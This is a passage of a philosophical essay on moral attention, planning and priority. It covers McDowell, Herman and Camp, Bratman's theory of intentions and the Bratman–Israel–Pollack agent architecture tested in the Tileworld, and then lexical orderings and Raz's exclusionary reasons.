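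### Silenced considerations

John McDowell's *Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?* (1978) suggests a different account of how John and Joan differ. It argues that a virtuous person's view of a situation can be enough to explain what she does, without a further desire that someone with the same view might lack. On this account, John's failure to be moved shows that he doesn't fully share Joan's view of the situation, not that he shares it but wants something different.

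McDowell adds that when a virtuous person sees that something is required of her, considerations on the other side are silenced rather than outweighed. Suppose a patient collapses just as Lindqvist is about to take a break she badly needs. Her tiredness would still be some reason to walk away if it were only outweighed, but if it is silenced, it is no reason at all to walk away in these circumstances, even though on another night it would be a good reason to sit down. McDowell uses this to distinguish virtue from self-control, since a self-controlled nurse helps but has to resist the pull of the break.

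If helping has a weight of 100 and a missed break has a weight of 1, one missed break counts for very little, but 101 of them would outweigh helping. If the breaks are silenced, adding more of them changes nothing. Someone who prefers to talk of weights could reply that weights depend on circumstances, and that a missed break has a weight of 0 when someone has collapsed. This reply gives the same verdict as McDowell's view, and leaves a disagreement about whether a virtuous person must be free of inner conflict. It seems harsh to deny that Lindqvist is virtuous because she felt a moment's regret. McDowell can allow the regret, so long as she doesn't treat what she is giving up as a reason to leave.

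Silencing is also different from failing to notice. Lindqvist may be acutely aware of how tired she is, so her tiredness may rank high in her priority structure, in Watzl's sense, while giving her no reason to walk away.

### Rules of moral salience

Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, gives learned attention a definite place in moral reasoning. Kant held that people should test their maxims, the principles on which they propose to act, by asking whether they could will everyone to act on them. The result depends on what a person puts into the maxim. Someone who thinks of a false promise as "saying what gets me the loan" may never test it as a lie. Herman therefore argues in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) that people need rules of moral salience. Moral judgement then goes as follows:

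1. The rules pick out features of the situation that need moral attention, such as that an act would be a lie or would break a promise.
2. The person forms a maxim that mentions those features.
3. She tests whether she could will everyone to act on it.
4. She judges the act by the result.

The rules pick out the morally relevant features of a situation before any moral principle is applied. They do not settle what to do. For example, the rule that lying is morally salient leaves open whether a particular lie is wrong.

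Brewer (2001), in *Rethinking our Maxims*, accepts that virtue requires learned patterns of awareness but thinks that this requires a bigger change to Kantian theory than Kantians have realised. Kantians tend to say that a maxim is a principle the person consciously affirms and that nothing counts as an action without one. Together these claims imply that very little counts as action. Brewer proposes to drop the requirement of conscious affirmation. On his view, a person's maxims depend partly on emotions and desires that her upbringing has shaped.

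### The particularist objection

In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) uses "particularists" to mean those who think people can perceive what is morally relevant without rules. Tsu argues that a finite list of rules could never cover everything that might be salient. Yellow shoelaces normally don't matter morally, but they become salient if a man has promised his girlfriend that he will wear them on a date. Herman could say that the rule about promises covers the shoelaces. Tsu replies that a man who takes the rule seriously might still fail to notice which laces he has put on after a long day's work, and that his commitment to keeping promises is not in doubt if he changes them as soon as his girlfriend reminds him.

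This shows that having the rule isn't enough to make someone notice. It also counts against treating the filter as a belief about what matters, because the man has the same belief every evening but remembers the laces only on some of them.

Tsu also argues that the rules aren't necessary, drawing on McDowell's idea that what is morally salient may have no common "shape" in non-moral terms. Causing pain is usually salient, but hardly salient when a nurse takes blood for a cholesterol test. Lying isn't salient in a card game whose rules allow bluffing. Herman accepts that her rules have exceptions, since rules that listed every exception would be too complicated to guide anyone. Tsu concludes that the rules merely summarise what people already perceive.

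Herman has a better answer than Tsu allows. A rule about where to look can be useful even if people often find nothing there. A nurse who always notices that a needle hurts will usually dismiss the thought at once, but she will be quicker to stop when a patient is in real distress. The exceptions therefore don't make the rule a bad guide, though they make it less plausible that moral perception consists only of such rules.

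Particularists still have to explain how anyone learns to see what is salient. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that people with limited minds could learn to apply a moral concept to new cases only if the cases had some pattern in common. Tsu prefers Paul Churchland's account, on which networks of neurons learn what typical examples are like and recognise new cases by their similarity to them. That would also explain why some cases are more typical than others. The account doesn't settle the dispute, because similarity to a set of examples might itself count as a pattern, even if nobody could state it. But if moral perception works like this, a person's moral sensitivity goes beyond the general moral claims she could write down.

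### Camp's perspectives

Elisabeth Camp (2019) takes this thought beyond morality in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*. She starts from the rich intuitive pictures people have of particular individuals or kinds, which she calls characterizations. A feature can matter in such a picture by being prominent, meaning that it comes to mind quickly, or by being central, meaning that it explains many of the other features. Barack Obama's ears may be prominent in someone's picture of him without explaining anything. Changing one feature can rearrange the rest, so the same gesture can look threatening or merely awkward depending on how one sees the person making it.

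A perspective is an open-ended disposition to form characterizations. It leads a person to notice certain kinds of features, explain them in certain ways and respond with certain feelings, even when she meets something new. Camp argues that perspectives are not beliefs.

The first concerns characterizations. With enough effort, one could list everything in someone's picture of another person, including which features are prominent and which are central. But accepting the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the picture. People find themselves seeing others through stereotypes they reject. They can accept that a scientific diagram is a good way to think about particles and still be unable to think that way.

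The second stage concerns perspectives. Camp thinks a perspective can't be written out as a list of claims, and that two people can share one without agreeing on any particular claim. Almost all leaders of evangelical churches hold that a good evangelical Christian must regard Christianity as the only way to eternal life. Yet in a 2008 survey that Camp cites, 51% of evangelical Christians said belief in other religions can also lead to eternal life. Camp thinks these Christians still share a perspective with their leaders because they notice, explain and care about many of the same things.

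The first stage is more convincing than the second. Even if no single belief is essential to a shared perspective, each person's perspective could still be made up of her own beliefs, since different beliefs could lead different people to notice the same things. Yumuşak (2024), in *What's in a perspective?*, also considers reading Camp's perspectives as attitudes that include beliefs, on the view that to believe something is to have certain dispositions. Yumuşak sees a difficulty for this reading in Camp's claim that characterizations represent things even when they don't take the form of statements. But Camp is inclined to think that some beliefs involve characterizations, so the boundary between the two isn't sharp.

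Yumuşak's main objection is that Camp's perspectives are collections of dispositions with nothing to unify them. Jen, a feminist, pays attention to how men treat women at work and to whether people are becoming less tolerant of harassment. A man who harasses women may watch for the same things because he wants to avoid getting caught. Their patterns of attention overlap, but their perspectives are opposed. Yumuşak proposes that a perspective like Jen's is unified by a set of questions that guide her inquiries. This would bring perspectives closer to goals, since someone trying to answer a question is pursuing an outcome. But the example supports the view that attention and goals can vary independently, because two people with opposite goals notice much the same things.

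Camp thinks people have only partial control over their characterizations. They can direct their attention to some features and away from others, or try out an assumption, as the mother-in-law in Murdoch's example did. The new way of seeing may still not take hold, just as a person may fail to see the second figure in an ambiguous drawing. If it does take hold, it may do so suddenly or gradually. Longer training may bring it about even when a single attempt can't.

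### Whether the filter is belief or desire

People often notice what they believe to be important, but the filter doesn't seem to reduce to belief. A nurse who learns that grey skin can be a sign of a heart attack will probably notice it more. But the people in Anderson and colleagues' experiment believed that colour was irrelevant and still looked at red. One could reply that they had a hidden belief that red mattered. They would then have held contradictory beliefs, and the only evidence for the hidden one would be the pattern of attention it was supposed to explain.

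Desire is a more promising explanation. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that desires affect attention as well as action, which would explain why Joan notices other people's discomfort. It could also explain why colours associated with a reward draw the attention of people who like money. It less easily explains why people who want the same thing learn to notice different things.

Garre-Frutos and colleagues produced such a difference in 153 people. Everyone searched for a diamond and earned more points by answering faster. If a distractor appeared in one particular colour, that round's points were multiplied by ten. The experimenters occasionally asked one group which colour the distractor had been and the other group which side it had been on. The valuable colour slowed the first group by about 10 milliseconds compared with the other colour, but had no detectable effect on the second. The groups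 had the same incentive to earn points and did not differ significantly in how much they knew about the link between colour and points.

A defender of desire can point out that the groups also differed in their goals, since only the first had to remember colours. But that group had to remember both colours equally well, so the goal doesn't directly explain why the valuable one distracted them more. More plausibly, the goal led them to attend to colour, which allowed the rewards to shape what they noticed. If so, their goals helped to create the filter but are distinct from it.

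In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says that a person desires something, in one important sense, if the thought of it keeps coming to her in a favourable light, that is, if her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to count in favour of having it. Scanlon's example is wanting a new computer. He might keep looking at advertisements and taking an interest in new models, even though he judges that one would be of no real benefit to him.

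If Scanlon is right, some patterns of attention are desires. But his account explains desire by attention and apparent reasons, so it gives little help in explaining attention by desires a person already has. It also covers only part of what filters do. A red circle can catch a person's eye without seeming to count in favour of anything. When Okafor notices the man's grey skin, she may think it counts in favour of treating him sooner, but she needn't have thought this before she saw him.

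A tendency to notice grey skin, like Okafor's ranking of cues, doesn't add to the reasons for treating the man. McDowell would say that a virtuous nurse who sees that he needs help is already aware of a reason, and her awareness may be enough to explain why she goes to him. Her sensitivity explains only how she came to see his need.

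## Plans and policies that limit which options are considered

A patient's grey skin can't affect what Lindqvist does if she never notices it. But people also pass over options they have noticed, because they have already decided to do something else. Someone who has booked a flight home doesn't weigh the other ways of spending the evening, even if she can think of plenty.

### Intentions as settled questions

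The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of planning on this observation. He starts from what intentions about the future do, without assuming that they must reduce to anything else. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he describes a tempting alternative, on which a man intends to signal for a taxi if his raised arm is related in the right way to his desire for a taxi and his belief that raising his arm will get him one. On a similar view, his intention to fly home on Sunday is some combination of desires and beliefs.

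Intentions have to fit together in a way that desires don't. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Metapsychology's review of a later book by Bratman, notes that a person can want two incompatible things but can't rationally intend to get both. If she intends an end, she must also intend the means, whereas she can want something and only dream about it. An intention is also more than a belief about what one will do, since someone may be sure that she will oversleep tomorrow without having decided to.

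In Bratman's example, he intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, so he needs a way to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. That leaves a taxi and a bus, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost. His desires and beliefs supply the reasons he weighs, but his earlier intentions determine which options he considers. Bratman says that intentions provide "framework reasons". These reasons affect what it is rational to decide, but their force comes from the way planning helps people satisfy their rational desires overall.

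Bratman gives two reasons why people plan ahead instead of deciding everything when the time comes. They often have little time to think at the moment of action, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later activities. For example, his wife can't meet his plane if he hasn't settled when he is coming.

Like a plan, a policy limits which options a person considers, but it applies to a whole class of situations. If Okafor has decided never to answer the telephone during an assessment, she needn't consider whether to answer each time it rings. She adopted the policy for a reason, which according to Owens distinguishes it from a habit.

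None of this yet shows that plans are a separate layer. An intention to be in San Francisco on Sunday night represents an outcome and combines with beliefs about flights and taxis, so it is a goal in the sense used here. A better candidate for a separate layer is whatever determines when a person reconsiders a question she has settled.

### An architecture for planning agents

In 1988 Bratman and two artificial intelligence researchers turned this theory into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, give the agent beliefs, desires, a set of adopted plans, and a library of recipes for getting things done. Its practical reasoning has five parts:

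1. **Means–end reasoner.** This takes a plan that is still incomplete and proposes ways to complete it.
2. **Opportunity analyser.** This proposes options when the agent's surroundings change, including ways to avoid new threats.
3. **Compatibility filter.** This checks each option against the agent's existing plans and blocks any that conflict with them.
4. **Filter override.** Working alongside the filter, this checks whether an option meets one of a set of conditions for reopening a plan.
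5. **Deliberation.** This weighs the options that passed the filter. If a blocked option triggered the override, it weighs that option against the plan it conflicts with. The result is an intention, which joins the agent's plans.

Suppose an agent of this kind has Bratman's plans for Sunday. The means–end reasoner proposes the afternoon limousine, and the compatibility filter marks this as incompatible with meeting the friend. The limousine is a few dollars cheaper than a taxi, but small savings are not among the override's conditions, so the agent never deliberates about taking it. Now suppose a storm is due to close the roads at five o'clock. The opportunity analyser proposes the limousine again, and this time it triggers the override, because a risk of missing a flight is one of its conditions. The override only makes the agent deliberate between the limousine and the friend, so the agent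 may still decide to see the friend and fly on Monday.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less work than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest that it could compare only the times and places of activities. A filter this simple will make mistakes. It is "leaky" if it lets through options that conflict with the agent's plans, such as spending all its cash at lunch when it needs some for the bus. It is "clogged" if it blocks options that would fit, such as telephoning the airline during a taxi ride. Leaks lead to extra deliberation and to plans the agent can't carry out together, and clogs make the agent miss good options.

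### Caution and boldness

Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when an incompatible option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. They illustrate the possible results with Rosie, an imaginary robot that goes to repair a computer display and brings a new picture tube, expecting the old one to have burnt out.

| Case | Passes filter? | Triggers override? | Would deliberating change the plan? | Is deliberating worth it? | Example |
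|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | The contrast was turned down, so Rosie turns it up |
| 1b | No | Yes | Yes | No | Repairing the old tube is slightly better, but working this out takes too long |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No | The old tube is repairable but worn, so Rosie replaces it as planned |
| 3 | No | No | No | No | Rosie ignores a spare tube that is worse than the new one |
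| 4a | No | No | Yes | Yes | The spare is slightly better, and comparing the two would have been easy |
| 4b | No | No | Yes | No | The spare is slightly better, but comparing them would have delayed important work |
| 5 | Yes | – | – | – | The option goes to deliberation in the usual way |

Caution is worthwhile only in case 1a. Boldness is worthwhile in cases 3 and 4b, even though in 4b Rosie uses a worse tube than the one next to it. An agent reconsiders too readily if it often ends up in cases 1b and 2, and not readily enough if it often ends up in 4a.

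No override can prevent both wasted deliberation and missed improvements, so a designer has to accept more of one to get less of the other. An override that triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change would already have to identify the right choice, which would make the deliberation unnecessary. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one, although some of that thinking will be wasted. If spare tubes differ very little, Rosie should probably not reconsider which one to use, and accept that it will sometimes miss a better one.

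### Agents in the Tileworld

Martha Pollack, one of the designers of the architecture, and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world in 1990 to test agents like this. In the Tileworld, an agent moves around a grid and pushes tiles into holes to earn points, while new holes appear. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, describes how their agent worked. When it deliberated, it could estimate the "likely value" of a hole h as

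LV(h) = score(h) / [ dist(a, h) + Σ 2 × dist(h, tᵢ) ],

where a is the agent, the tᵢ are the tiles needed to fill the hole, and dist is the distance between two things. This is roughly the number of points per step of travel. The override used a much simpler rule. It reopened the agent's plan if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v,

where v is a threshold that the experimenters could set.

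Suppose v = 5, and the agent is on its way to hole A when holes B and C appear. Each needs one tile.

| Hole | Points | Steps to hole | Steps from hole to tile | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 3 | 10/10 = 1.0 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 15 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| C | 12 | 2 | 1 | 12/4 = 3.0 |

B is worth 10 points more than A, so it triggers the override. The agent deliberates and rejects B (case 2). C is worth only 2 points more than A, so the agent continues towards A, although it would have switched to C if it had deliberated. This is case 4a, assuming the deliberation would have been quick.

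David Kinny and Michael Georgeff (1991) simplified the world and replaced the override with a schedule for reconsidering. Their cautious agents reconsidered at every time step, their bold agents only after finishing what they were doing, and a third kind at intervals in between. As Cariani summarises the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast. The results must also depend on how long reconsidering takes, since an agent that could do it instantly would lose nothing by doing it constantly.

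Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* reports a larger experiment with the original kind of filter. The first Tileworld gave agents very little to deliberate about, so the new version added fuel, stockpiles of tiles, and bonuses for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. The least committed agent stopped to consider every change it perceived, while the most committed seldom reconsidered before completing its plan.

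More committed agents tended to score higher. The gap between the most and least committed agents was clearest at moderate rates of change. The t statistic, which measures the gap relative to the scatter in the scores, rose from 1.1 in the slowest world to 7.0 in a moderately fast one, then fell to 0.7 in the fastest. The gap was statistically significant in all but the slowest and fastest worlds. Pollack explains that when little changes, agents have few new options to filter and enough time to think about them. When the world changes faster, time spent thinking does more harm, but so does missing an opportunity, because an agent that can complete only a few tasks needs each of them to succeed. In the fastest world, both agents failed at nearly everything.

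According to Cariani's summary, Kinny and Georgeff found that cautious agents do better than bold ones in fast-changing worlds. In Pollack's experiment, the most committed agent scored higher on average than the least committed one at every rate of change, and only the size of its lead varied. The results may differ because a filter with an override still lets a committed agent respond to something important, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's bold agents had to finish their plans first. Kinny and Georgeff's results suggest that the same goal of scoring points can favour different degrees of commitment in different worlds.

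### What should trigger reconsideration

Pollack and Ringuette's override works only where options have point values. Cariani considers replacing points with overall desirability, so that an agent reconsiders whenever a new option is much more desirable than its current plan. But working out how desirable each option is would involve most of the deliberation the override is supposed to save.

Another approach treats deliberating as one more action whose value the agent can estimate. In a model by Martijn Schut and colleagues, a Tileworld agent roughly estimates the value of deliberating by dividing its average distance from places on the grid by the number of holes that have probably appeared since it last deliberated. It reconsiders if the result is smaller than its distance from the hole it intends to fill. If that hole is 6 steps away and the average distance is 8, the agent carries on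 after one new hole, when the result is 8, and reconsiders after two, when it is 4. Cariani objects that this ignores much of what matters, such as how many points the new holes are worth. He also doubts that it amounts to reasoning about reasoning, since the agent is only running a simple test on its surroundings.

His own proposal is that an agent should reconsider when a new option is much better in at least one respect that it can check at almost no cost. If dᵢ measures options in one such respect, the override is triggered when

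dᵢ(new option) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ

for at least one i. Each respect has its own threshold, τᵢ. In the example above, hole C would take 4 steps instead of 10. If the agent also checks the length of the route, with a threshold of 5 steps, it will now notice that C is worth considering.

The agent will still waste time on B. Adding another respect to the list can only make the agent reconsider more often, unless it also raises some thresholds. The proposal therefore gives a designer more to adjust but doesn't remove the trade-off that Bratman and colleagues described. Cariani has yet to compare it with its rivals in simulations. The proposal is a rule of thumb much like take-the-best, in that a difference in one respect is enough, but here that difference only starts deliberation.

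### Habits of non-reconsideration

People also need a way to decide when to reconsider a plan. Bratman imagines someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert, but arrives to find that tickets cost more than he expected or that a string quartet is playing nearby. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, which a person has no general reason to act on if his view of the situation turns out to be wrong. Bratman replies that this ignores reasons not to start again. The theatregoer's other plans may depend on the first one, and rethinking it takes time he could use for something else.

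Someone with a plan could in principle ask whether reconsidering it is worthwhile. But doing this regularly would be unworkable, so Bratman thinks people mostly rely on habits of reconsideration, which include mechanisms of salience and problem detection. What people notice therefore affects their plans as well as their first impressions. A theatregoer who always notices prices may reconsider going when he reaches the box office, while another with the same budget just buys a ticket.

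Bratman judges habits of reconsidering or not reconsidering plans by their long-term results. If a habit can be expected to serve a person's rational desires well enough, it is reasonable for him not to reconsider a plan when the habit keeps him from doing so, even if reconsidering would have changed his mind. One benefit is easier coordination, since people make lunch plans more readily with a friend who doesn't rethink them at every opportunity.

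This resembles rule utilitarianism, which judges acts by rules and rules by their consequences, and it faces a similar objection. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart asked why anyone who values a rule only for its consequences should follow it when breaking it would clearly be better, and called following it in such cases "superstitious rule-worship". Bratman answers by limiting his theory. Whatever his habits, a person must reconsider if it is obvious to him that doing so would be worthwhile and he has no special reason to distrust his judgement. Edward McClennen thinks a good policy can bind people even then, and the dispute depends on a puzzle about intending to drink a toxin. Bratman suggests that McClennen's stricter view may suit the design of artificial agents, since the designer can choose whichever strategy works best in the long run and the agent need not justify it to itself.

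*Strategies, scheduling effects, and the stability of intentions* (1992), a reply to Bratman, argues that intentions could be stable without any special habits. Any agent whose reasoning takes time has to schedule its mental tasks, and resistance to reconsidering can be a by-product of the schedule. This explanation is simpler and probably covers many cases in which people are too busy to think again. But something still has to determine which tasks come first, and that too can differ between agents with the same goals.

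Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, points to a different gap in Bratman's account: people sometimes abandon plans without reconsidering them. A habit that stops someone from rethinking a plan doesn't guarantee that they will carry it out.

### Refusing to reconsider

It can be rational not to reconsider a plan even when reconsidering would change one's mind. Hinchman (2017) asks why the person's view at the time of action shouldn't settle what is rational for her then, and answers that forming an intention involves expecting to be "swept along" by a story about oneself. Holton (2009), in *Strength of Will*, gives a more practical example. A ship's commander knows that an attack is coming from somewhere within a 30-degree arc. She could calculate the attacker's exact position and use a single missile, but she expects more attacks, so she decides to fire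 a barrage across the whole arc. If she stopped to reconsider, she would find the position and change her plan. It is still rational for her not to stop, because firing the extra missiles saves her time. But if she did reconsider and concluded that she should change the plan, Holton says, it would be irrational not to change it.

In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton argues that people keep resolutions by refusing to reconsider them. Resolutions are intentions meant to withstand desires that a person expects to have later. Someone who has given up smoking can remind herself of her resolution, and even of the reasons for it, without treating the matter as open. Holton compares this to inspecting the bolts on a sluice gate without removing them.

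Holton thinks sticking to a resolution takes will-power, a capacity distinct from both desires and intentions. Reformed alcoholics are more likely to relapse when they are tired, anxious or depressed, and these states seem to weaken resolutions of every kind. The simpler explanation is that tiredness affects one general capacity, rather than strengthening many separate desires. Holton also cites experiments in which people who had just resisted one temptation gave up sooner on an unrelated task, but later attempts to repeat such results have often failed, which weakens this part of his case.

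A resolution can seem to create a new reason to act. Holton describes a young smoker who ought to quit soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. It is reasonable for her to refuse this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop today, but not if she has resolved to stop next week. Bratman rejects as "bootstrapping" the idea that people can give themselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it. Holton considers the response that breaking a resolution weakens a person's will-power and her confidence in it. On this view, the smoker's reason to refuse comes from the value of being able to keep resolutions, and the habit of not reconsidering does not itself have to justify refusing.

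### Why intentions resist their rivals

In *The Will*, Carruthers gives a psychological explanation for why people rarely consider alternatives to what they already intend. When someone notices that an option would get in the way of an existing goal, she feels slightly bad about it, which discourages her from considering it further. Active intentions also direct attention and memory towards what is relevant to carrying them out, and attending to one thing suppresses its competitors. For example, a student who remembers that she meant to study starts wondering where she left the textbook, and so thinks less about her favourite video game. Plans for movement likewise suppress competing movements.

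If this is right, people may not need a separate compatibility filter, because much of what such a filter would do would be a side effect of pursuing a goal. The bad feeling can come only after a person has begun to consider an option, whereas the suppression of attention can keep her from considering it at all. Carruthers adds that some people value being steadfast, which can give them a desire to carry out an intention when they recall it. That part of the explanation fits easily within the belief–desire model.

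Carruthers holds that the ability to stick to intentions varies between people and within one person over time. It increases as the prefrontal cortex matures, and stress reduces it. He also thinks that much of what people call will-power is skill at redirecting attention or changing the situation. Experiments by Walter Mischel that Holton describes support this. Children could ring a bell to get one cookie immediately or wait for two. They were worse at waiting when they could see the cookies, and those who waited longest covered their eyes, sang to themselves or, in one case, took a nap.

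### Whether readiness to reconsider is a separate layer

Two Tileworld agents with the same goals, beliefs and plans can have different thresholds. An agent with v = 5 will stop to think about hole B, and one with v = 15 won't. The threshold explains why the second agent carries on to hole A, but it isn't a reason to fill A. The agent doesn't weigh the threshold either, because the threshold determines whether the agent weighs anything. So the threshold passes the tests of independent variation and of having no justifying role.

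A defender of the belief–desire model could describe the threshold as a belief about how much better an option must be before it is worth thinking about. The designer may well have such a belief, but the agent uses the number in only one comparison and can't combine it with news that the world is changing faster to work out a better threshold. The description is more plausible for people, because someone who rarely reconsiders may think that second thoughts usually waste time. It is less plausible for the student after a sleepless night, who may give up studying more easily without having changed her mind about the value of second thoughts.

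It is harder to show that an override or a habit persists after the reasons for it are gone. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might eventually adjust its own override, raising the thresholds when it deliberates fruitlessly and lowering them when it misses too many opportunities. The better it did this, the less its override would outlast the reasons for it. Bratman's limit on habits has a similar effect, because a rational person's habits give way when it is obvious that she should think again.

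Real people may be slower to adapt. If Okafor learned on a chaotic ward never to rethink the order in which she sees patients, she might keep following that rule on a quiet ward where she knows she has time. An experimenter could test for this by training people on a task that penalizes reconsidering, then telling them the penalty is gone and seeing whether they still stick to their first plan.

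## Priority orderings and reasons that exclude other reasons

Someone who does reopen a plan has to decide which considerations come first. Both nurses would say they put safety before speed, but this could mean several things. Safety may have more weight, so that only a big gain in speed can make up for a small loss of safety. It may come first in a lexical order, in which speed matters only between options that are equally safe. Or something may exclude speed from the decision entirely.

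### Weight, lexical order and exclusion

Suppose the emergency department has to choose between two plans for the night shift. Under plan A, waiting will harm 10 patients a year and the average wait will be 90 minutes. Under plan B, waiting will harm 11 patients a year and the average wait will be 40 minutes. If the department uses weights, it adds up points for harm and for minutes and chooses the plan with the lower total.

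| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 points per patient, 1 per minute | 300 + 90 = 390 | 330 + 40 = 370 | B |
| 60 points per patient, 1 per minute | 600 + 90 = 690 | 660 + 40 = 700 | A |
| Lexical order, harm first | 10 | 11 | A |
| Waiting times excluded | 10 | 11 | A |

The last three rules agree here but differ over other plans. A plan that harms 11 patients and cuts the average wait to 20 minutes scores 680 under the heavier weights, so it beats plan A. It still loses under the lexical order, and would even if nobody had to wait. Another plan harms 10 patients, like plan A, but has an average wait of 60 minutes. The lexical order favours this plan because its shorter wait breaks the tie. If waiting times are excluded, the shorter wait gives the department no reason to prefer it to plan A.

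A large enough weight can sometimes give the same ranking as a lexical order. If harm is counted in whole patients, each minute of average wait counts as one point, and the average wait can't exceed ten hours, then any weight above 600 points per patient makes harm to one patient outweigh any difference in waiting time. Steeply falling weights likewise match take-the-best, which is also a lexical procedure.

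### A ranking without a utility function

The copying fails if harm can vary continuously. The expected number of harmed patients might be 10, 10.1 or 10.001, and however heavily the department weighs harm, a shorter wait will outweigh some small enough difference in harm. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no other formula works either. When both quantities are continuous, no assignment of real numbers to the options, which economists call a utility function, always gives better options higher numbers.

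The short proof in Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, works by contradiction. Applied to safety and speed, it goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is a utility function u. At any level of safety s, a fast plan is better than a slow one, so u(s, fast) > u(s, slow). This leaves a gap between the two numbers.
2. If t is safer than s, even a slow plan at t is better than a fast plan at s, so u(t, slow) > u(s, fast). The gap for t therefore lies entirely above the gap for s, and no two gaps overlap.
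3. Every gap contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers. Since the gaps don't overlap, each level of safety has a fraction of its own.
4. But one can put all the fractions in a list (first, second, third and so on), and one can't do this with all the points on a continuous scale. There are too few fractions, so u cannot exist.

The proof needs only two levels of speed, so the difficulty comes from the continuity of the more important quantity. Shi, Wang and Zhang, in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, give the exact condition. A lexical order has a utility function if and only if at most one attribute has too many levels to list, and that attribute, if there is one, comes last. Counting harm in whole patients meets this condition. With h patients harmed and an average wait of w minutes, one function that works is

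u = −h − w / (1 + w).

Plan A gets about −10.99, and a plan that harms 11 patients with no waiting at all gets −11.

Debreu's result shows that a person can rank options consistently without a common scale on which she trades one thing for another. It doesn't show that her priorities are separate from her goals. A lexical order is still a ranking of outcomes, so one can describe it as wanting safety above all, and speed where it doesn't reduce safety. The belief–desire model never required desires to fit on a single scale. Real people also can't distinguish infinitely many levels of safety, and Dean also proves that a utility function exists whenever one can list the options. But the existence of a utility function doesn't settle whether the person calculates anything or just goes down a list of priorities.

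### Ann's investment

A reason can exclude other reasons without ranking outcomes. Joseph Raz introduced this idea in the 1970s and set it out in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma 2024) examines one of his main examples, in which a friend offers a woman called Ann a complicated investment, and the offer expires at midnight. It may be a very good one, but she has had a long and upsetting day and is too tired to trust her judgement. Her friend points out that refusing to consider the offer amounts to rejecting it. Ann agrees and rejects it, because she thinks she has a reason not to act on its merits. She doesn't claim that the reasons against investing are stronger than the reasons in favour.

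For Raz, a first-order reason is a reason for or against an act, such as the return that Ann could expect on her money. A second-order reason is a reason to act, or not to act, on another reason. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons. Perry (1989) explains in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* that, for Raz, an exclusionary reason always defeats the first-order reasons it covers, however strong they are, because it belongs to a higher order. But it may cover only some of the reasons that bear on a choice.

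Another of Raz's characters, Colin, has promised his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when choosing his school. If Colin pays for an expensive school, he can't afford to leave his job and write the book he has long wanted to write. His promise excludes this consideration without cancelling it. Heuer explains in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* that Raz thinks this because a parent who pays high fees still bears a real cost, and a parent who finds that the cheap school nearby is also the best one has been lucky. Neither would make sense if the promise had made the cost stop mattering.

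Colin's case also differs from using a heuristic. When Okafor uses take-the-best, she ignores the patients' ages because she stops looking before she gets to them. Colin may know exactly what the fees are and still have a reason not to act on them.

### Binding rules and rules of thumb

Raz uses exclusion to explain what makes a rule binding. On his account, a binding rule is a first-order reason to do what it requires and also an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons against doing it. An ordinary rule of thumb does not exclude reasons in this way. It sums up what usually works, and a person can set it aside when she sees that the present case is different. However, some rules that people call rules of thumb do exclude reasons. Perry reports Raz's view that a person may do better by following a rule she fixed in advance, because she expects her judgement to be impaired or because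 judging every case would take too much time.

John Rawls had drawn a similar distinction in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955). On the summary conception, a rule summarizes how past cases turned out, and anyone may ask whether following it is best this time. On the practice conception, rules define an activity. A baseball batter who asks for a fourth strike because it would be best on the whole just this once has misunderstood the game. Rawls thought promising was a practice of this kind. One can ask whether the practice is good to have, but someone who keeps promises only when doing so is best on the whole hasn't grasped what a promise is.

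Many binding rules don't define anything. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), describes rules as entrenched generalisations. Suppose a restaurant bans dogs because dogs tend to annoy the customers. That generalisation holds in general but not for a quiet old dog that sleeps under the table. An owner who treats the ban as a rule of thumb will let this dog in, but one who has entrenched it will keep the dog out, even though doing so does nothing for her customers.

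People who follow an entrenched rule can therefore seem not to respond when a reason no longer applies, even though they do. For example, if the triage nurses have agreed to call whoever has waited longest, that agreement may give Lindqvist a reason to call the next man even if he is enjoying his book and wouldn't mind another hour. But if the department dropped the rule and told everyone, and she still followed it a year later, habit would better explain what she does.

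### Whether exclusion does any work

Himma argues that nobody needs exclusionary reasons to decide what to do. Considering an offer is itself an act, and Ann's tiredness is an ordinary reason against it. She can weigh the reasons for and against deciding tonight and conclude that she shouldn't. Colin can treat his promise as a very strong reason that only a catastrophe would outweigh. Jeremy, a soldier in another of Raz's examples, can treat his commanding officer's order to take a tradesman's van the same way. In Himma's view, the examples show that it is coherent to think in terms of exclusion, but not that rationality ever requires it.

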